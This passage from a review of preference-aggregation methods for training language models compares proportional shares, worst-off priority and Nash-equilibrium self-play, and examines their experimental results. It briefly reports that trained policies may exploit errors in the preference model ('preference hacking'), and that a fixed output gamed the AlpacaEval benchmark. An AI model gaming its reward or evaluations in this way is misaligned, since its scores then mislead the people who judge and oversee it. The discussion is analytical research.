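Proportional shares let a policy express more views, which helps when people want variety, as with requests for story ideas. The shares also change gradually as the population changes. But each response gives only one answer, so someone from a 20% minority gets the majority's answer 80% of the time. On a factual question, the policy would repeat a false claim in proportion to how many people believe it. Like random dictatorship, exact proportional shares also ignore how people rank the options below their first choice.

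Giving priority to the worst-off makes most sense when some groups have more at stake than others. In the college admissions example, it would keep the chatbot mentioning the Pell Grant. But it ignores the size of each group. If one annotator in a thousand wants a fourth answer, D, and every group cares only about its favourite, D gets a quarter of the probability. The outcome also depends on how the developer defines the groups, since a minority inside a larger group gets no protection of its own.

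Personalisation can reduce the conflict. If the policy knows that a user wants short answers, it doesn't need to balance that wish against other people's. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. It also doesn't help when an answer affects people other than the user.

### Proportional shares and harmful answers

Suppose 2% of annotators prefer an answer that helps someone stalk a former partner, and everyone else prefers a refusal. If these are the only two answers, the proportional policy gives the harmful one 2% of the time, or about 20,000 times in a million such requests.

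Raising λ to 10 would reduce the harmful answer's probability to about one in 700,000, but it would also reduce the probability of a legitimate 30% minority's answer to 0.8%. This happens because the formula depends only on win rates and doesn't account for whether an unpopular answer is harmful.

Another possible limit is the proportional veto core, which Alamdari and colleagues adapted from voting theory. Roughly, it lets any x% of people veto x% of the possible policies. If there are only two possible answers, and 80% of people want to avoid the harmful one while 20% want it, the rule still gives the harmful answer 20% of the time. If there are ten harmless alternatives and people care only about whether the answer is harmful, the figure falls to about 2%. The protection therefore depends on how many harmless answers the developer counts, which is a poor basis for a safety rule.

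Wojtowicz and colleagues limit harm more directly. When utilities are linear in known features, they derive methods that maximise average utility while limiting how much any individual or group may be harmed. This protects people whose utilities the developer has measured, but the former partner in the example may not be among them, and annotators' win rates don't directly measure how much the answer would harm that person.

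A developer can also remove certain answers before aggregating preferences and apply proportional shares only to the rest. This would exclude help with stalking while leaving room for disagreement about tone, politics or religion. The developer, or some public process, has to decide what to exclude. If a majority vote decides this, the majority could remove a minority's harmless views.

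## How have these methods performed in experiments?

In most published experiments, a language model compares how well the trained policies answer a standard set of instructions. Policies trained by self-play usually do better than the models they started from, and often better than policies trained with DPO. These results do not show that aiming for an equilibrium caused the gain, because the methods also differ in which answers they train on and how carefully researchers tuned them. In several experiments, the preferences also came from a scalar reward model.

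### Summaries judged by PaLM 2

Munos and colleagues tested NLHF on summarizing online posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons. On held-out comparisons, the preference model matched people's choices up to 78% of the time and the reward model up to 76%. All the policies started from the same fine-tuned model and trained for 10,000 steps. PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, then compared every two policies on 2,000 pairs of summaries.

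| Opponent during training | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| Mixture, 12.5% weight on the starting model | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| Mixture, 25% | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| Mixture, 37.5% | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| Mixture, 50% | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| Mixture, 75% | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| Starting model only | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The mixtures are versions of Nash-MD. The best one clearly beat RLHF, with a win rate of 59.8% and a sampling error of at most 2.3 percentage points. But it was the best of twelve NLHF policies, and the win rate rises and falls between neighbouring mixture weights by more than sampling error would explain, so differences between training runs may account for part of its lead. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that either approach is superior, and that a fair comparison is difficult because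 the two rely on different learned models.

The policy that trained only against the starting model lost to self-play 79% of the time. The ceiling on win rates is a more likely explanation than the lack of a moving opponent, because RLHF also trained on a fixed score and did about as well as self-play. Once a policy beats the starting model 94% of the time, it has little left to gain and may start to exploit errors in the preference model. Munos and colleagues suspect such "preference hacking". A fitted Bradley–Terry reward has no ceiling, so it can still score an excellent summary above a good one.

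Preference cycles probably had little effect on these results. PaLM 2's judgments ranked the 14 policies in a single order, except for four that were so closely matched that sampling error could explain the cycles among them.

### Self-play on chat benchmarks

Gokul Swamy and co-authors, who introduced SPO in 2024, tested it on simulated control tasks with cyclic or noisy preferences, where it learned faster than methods that fit a reward. Most later work tested chat models on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, and a judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. Because judges tend to favour long answers, researchers often report a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if length gave neither side an advantage. Arena-Hard works similarly with 500 harder prompts, while MT-Bench uses 80 two-turn questions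 and scores answers out of 10.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced SPPO and tested it on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The preferences came from PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. Snorkel AI had already trained the same starting model with three rounds of DPO, also using PairRM, so its model is a useful baseline. After three rounds, SPPO scored 23.3% on Arena-Hard and Snorkel's model scored 20.7%. *S-SPPO* (2026) lists length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval of 14.7% for the starting model, 26.4% for Snorkel's and 28.5% for SPPO. Repeated DPO therefore produced most of the improvement that SPPO did. SPPO's answers were 29% longer than the starting model's, compared with 63% longer for DPO and 58% longer for IPO.

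Rosset and colleagues introduced Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) the same year. In their largest run, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a length-controlled win rate of 33% against GPT-4 Turbo, which had also rated the training answers and written some of them. After three rounds of a smaller run, DNO had a raw win rate of 25%, compared with 18% for DPO on a fixed dataset, but its answers had at least doubled in length.

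### Running Direct Nash Optimization again

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, reimplemented DNO's practical version and applied it to two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote five answers per prompt, and GPT-4o added a sixth and rated all six from 0 to 6. They then trained the policy with the DPO loss on pairs of answers whose ratings were far enough apart. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o, which was also the judge.

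| Model | Llama win rate | Llama answer length (characters) | Mistral win rate | Mistral answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 1,375 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% | 2,173 | 7.1% | 1,465 |
| DNO, first round | 39.0% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 2,424 |
| DNO, third round | 45.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 7,506 |
| Larger model from the same family | 41.4% | 1,873 | 23.1% | 1,464 |

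The trained Llama model scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters. But Tsai and colleagues point out that a small model trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy, had already outscored a larger model from the same family on this benchmark, so such a result is weak evidence for any particular algorithm.

Ablations show that a good part of DNO's gain depended on having a stronger model's answers to learn from, which is unrelated to equilibria. In a separate set of runs, the full method scored 43.9%, about 12 points above the starting model. Three changes each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points: removing GPT-4o's own answers, no longer reusing pairs from earlier rounds, and accepting only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer won. Varying the number of answers the policy wrote per prompt changed the score by at most 2.1 points.

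Training can rely less on GPT-4o. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the answers instead, the 8B model reached 40.1%, keeping 62% of the gain. Mistral kept 82% of its gain with Mistral Large as the rater.

The practical version also departs from the theory. GPT-4o gives each answer a single score, so the resulting preferences among the six answers to a prompt cannot form a cycle. The algorithm's guarantees assume exact updates and apply to the average of all the policies, but the practical version uses approximate updates and returns a single policy. Tsai and colleagues describe this version as iterative DPO on the policy's own answers, with a different way of building the preference pairs.

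### Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization

In their 2026 ICLR conference paper, Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B for three rounds on preferences from ArmoRM, a scalar reward model. GPT-5-mini judged the answers.

| Method | New answers each round | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | No | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
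| SimPO | No | 55.2% | 45.0% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | Yes | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
| INPO | Yes | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| MNPO | Yes | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

MNPO came first on all three benchmarks, but the size of its lead depended on the judge. Over three runs on AlpacaEval, it led INPO by 4.8 points with an older GPT-4 model as judge, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 1.0 with GPT-5-mini. With Llama-3-8B as the starting model, MNPO scored 42.9% and INPO 41.5%.

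Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to having more opponents. MNPO's score rose from 54.3% with two players to 57.3% with three, but only to 57.4% with four. However, they also classify INPO as a three-player method, so the number of players does not explain MNPO's lead over it. The two methods weight their opponents differently. Wu and colleagues also tried several values for MNPO's weights and step size, but ran INPO with its published settings.

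The training did little harm to other abilities. The average score over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction following rose from 70.3 to 71.1. On a 2024 mathematics competition, MNPO scored 3.3% and all the baselines scored zero, but the competition had only 30 problems, so the difference is one correct answer.

### Exploratory Nash preference optimisation

Nan and colleagues tested DENPO, a practical version of ENPO that replaces the search for the explorer policy with a DPO-style loss, so that the explorer favours answers whose probability has just increased. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with 20,000 prompts each, using preferences from Skywork, another scalar reward model. They compared it with INPO and with XPO, a version of online DPO that also encourages exploration. The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs, with GPT-4o-mini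 as the judge.

| Method | Step size | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 34.8% | 36.4% |
| XPO | – | 47.1 ± 1.5% | 45.3 ± 2.6% |
| INPO | Default | 53.7 ± 0.4% | 50.8 ± 1.9% |
| INPO | 8 times larger | 30.2 ± 2.4% | 17.7 ± 5.4% |
| DENPO | Default | 52.0 ± 1.3% | 50.7 ± 2.1% |
| DENPO | 8 times larger | 58.3 ± 1.0% | 55.1 ± 2.2% |

At the default step size, DENPO did slightly worse than INPO, and it did better only with larger steps. INPO's scores fell with each increase in step size, and with the largest steps they were below the starting model's. The runs with the largest steps also used a KL penalty that was four times weaker. The results therefore fit the theory in two ways, since large steps can make self-play spiral outwards and a weak penalty makes it more important to find rare answers. But DENPO adds both exploration and a term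 that keeps the policy close to its recent answers, and the main comparison changes both at once, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

DENPO took about 16 GPU-hours per round and INPO about 7. To match DENPO's computation, Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run to six rounds, but its Arena-Hard score fell to 33.8%, below that of the starting model. The best earlier checkpoint in that run reached 54.0% on AlpacaEval, compared with 57.9% for DENPO after three rounds. Extra computation therefore doesn't fully explain DENPO's advantage, although that advantage still depends on using the benchmark scores to pick the best of four step sizes.

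### Fresh answers or a different objective?

Many comparisons with DPO don't separate the effect of the game from the effect of fresh answers. Self-play methods draw new answers from the current policy, while ordinary DPO trains on a fixed dataset that another model may have written. Fresh answers help even without a game. According to Tsai and colleagues, Yunhao Tang and co-authors found in 2024 that better data coverage or quality alone could not explain the advantage of online training, and pointed to sampling from the current policy as the decisive factor. Lanchantin and co-authors found in 2025 that refreshing the answers every few updates works about as well as refreshing them constantly, and much better than never refreshing them.

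A fairer test of the equilibrium objective compares methods that all use fresh answers.

| Comparison | Measure | RLHF or DPO-style method | Equilibrium method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and self-play | Direct comparison by PaLM 2 | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| RLHF and the best Nash-MD policy | Direct comparison by PaLM 2 | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Repeated DPO and SPPO | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 26.4% | 28.5% |
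| XPO and INPO | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 47.1% | 53.7% |

The equilibrium method did better in three of the four rows, but none of them isolates the effect of the objective. Nash-MD benefited from being chosen among many variants. XPO takes half its answers from the reference policy, and Nan and colleagues report only one setting for it but four step sizes for INPO.

Online DPO is also closer to self-play than it looks from its loss function. Suppose each round draws both answers of every pair from the current policy, collects new preferences and uses the current policy as the reference. DPO then favours answers with a high average win rate against the current policy, as self-play does. If the current policy is the maximal lottery for the eleven annotators, A, B and C each win half the time against it. The best-fitting reward is then the same for all three answers, so DPO leaves the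 policy unchanged. In this example, repeated DPO of this kind therefore has the same fixed point as self-play. Comparing the two mostly tests how they move towards that point, not which voting rule works better.

The effect of the preference model is easier to isolate, because *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* used the same self-play training with its general preference model and with a Bradley–Terry reward. Policies trained with the general preference model had consistently higher win rates. These win rates were not adjusted for answer length, so longer answers could account for part of the difference.

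Tuning can matter more than any of these choices. Tsai and colleagues found that switching between two learning rates changed win rates by 5 to 10 points. In their runs, SPPO and online DPO both ended slightly below the starting model, although other groups had improved models with both. They drew no conclusions about the two methods because they had tuned only the learning rate.

### What the judges measure

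Using a language model as a judge can also favour one method over another. In the DNO experiments, GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers, rated the others and judged the results. Li and co-authors, cited by Tsai and colleagues, measured preference leakage, a judge's tendency to favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The average leakage score was about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the answers, and 3% to 9% when the two models only belonged to the same family.

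Length control helps, but Mistral's answers became more than five times as long under DNO, and a regression adjustment may not fully correct for such a large change. AlpacaEval is also easy to exploit. Zheng and co-authors reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% with a program that returned the same specially designed text for every instruction.

The results of Wu and colleagues give another reason for caution. The untrained Gemma-2-9B scored 50% on AlpacaEval and Llama 3.3 70B scored 29%, but on Arena-Hard Gemma scored 45% and Llama 59%. Since the two benchmarks rank these models in opposite orders by wide margins, a gain of one or two points on either is weak evidence that people would find the answers more useful.

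### Hardly any test involved people who disagree

The theory predicts that the methods will differ most clearly when annotators disagree. An experiment can test this prediction only if its source of preferences preserves that disagreement.

| Experiment | Largest model trained | Source of preferences | Could it express a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | T5X-L | Preference model trained on human comparisons | Yes |
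| *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* | Mistral-7B | PairRM preference model | Yes |
| Tsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o's ratings from 0 to 6 | No |
| Wu and colleagues, main experiment | Gemma-2-9B | ArmoRM reward model | No |
| Nan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Skywork reward model | No |

In the last two rows, any disagreement had been reduced to a scalar reward before training began, so RLHF and NLHF would choose the same answer without a KL penalty. MNPO's and DENPO's gains over other methods therefore come from better optimisation or more useful regularisation. They don't show whether a maximal lottery serves a divided population better than the Borda rule.

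Wu and colleagues tested conflicting preferences in a second version of MNPO, which trains three policies, each with a different reward model. The policies scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval, and each did better with two opponents than with one. But the reward models are three measures of quality and don't represent different groups of people. GPT-5-mini again judged all the answers, so the scores don't show whether each policy satisfied its own reward model or offered a good compromise.

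Horwitz and colleagues measured more than average performance. Their risk-sensitive policies had better safety results, including on categories of harm held out from training, with no statistically significant drop in overall win rate. But these categories describe prompts and answers rather than users, so a policy can do well in every category while one group of users consistently dislikes it.

The toy experiments with colours and the tests of proportional policies included conflicting preferences, but their annotators were simulated. Another experiment used votes from real people on LMArena, whose preferences differed by language, but it chose among already trained models rather than training one.

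### Use by developers

Developers have released models trained on pairwise judgements. For example, Snorkel used PairRM to choose preferred and rejected answers, then trained its Mistral model on those pairs with DPO. Using pairwise judgements does not by itself make a method NLHF, because a developer can use them to pick a winner and a loser and then train with any loss.

The experiments with explicit equilibrium methods are research studies on small models. Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, presented theirs as a proof of concept. Tsai and colleagues, at the chip-design software company Synopsys, ran theirs on a single machine with four GPUs. None of the studies in the table above describes a commercial assistant trained with NLHF. A developer may still use such a method, since companies do not always publish how they train their models.

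### An experiment that would compare the rules

A direct test would be to train the same starting model under several aggregation rules, using preferences from groups known to disagree, and then ask those groups to judge the results. Several people from each group would compare at least three answers to every prompt, and a random code would link each person's judgements. The prompts should include cases where the rules choose different answers, such as when the Borda and Condorcet winners differ, because otherwise the policies could turn out much the same.

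The developer could train one preference model per group on these judgements and use the models' predictions to train every policy. For NLHF, the developer would combine the groups' predicted win rates into one. For RLHF, the developer would fit a scalar reward to those combined win rates and then hold it fixed. The other two policies could be a proportional one and one that protects the worst-off group. All four would generate new answers during training, receive the same amount of tuning and stay equally close to the starting model, so the main remaining difference would be the aggregation rule.

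New members of each group would then compare the policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote them. They would also rate how much each answer matters to them, because win rates don't measure how much a group gains or loses. Researchers would need about 800 independent judgements per pair of policies in each group to detect a win rate of 55% reliably. Four policies make six pairs, so three groups would need to make about 14,400 judgements in total, less than a sixth of the number of human comparisons that Munos and colleagues used for training.
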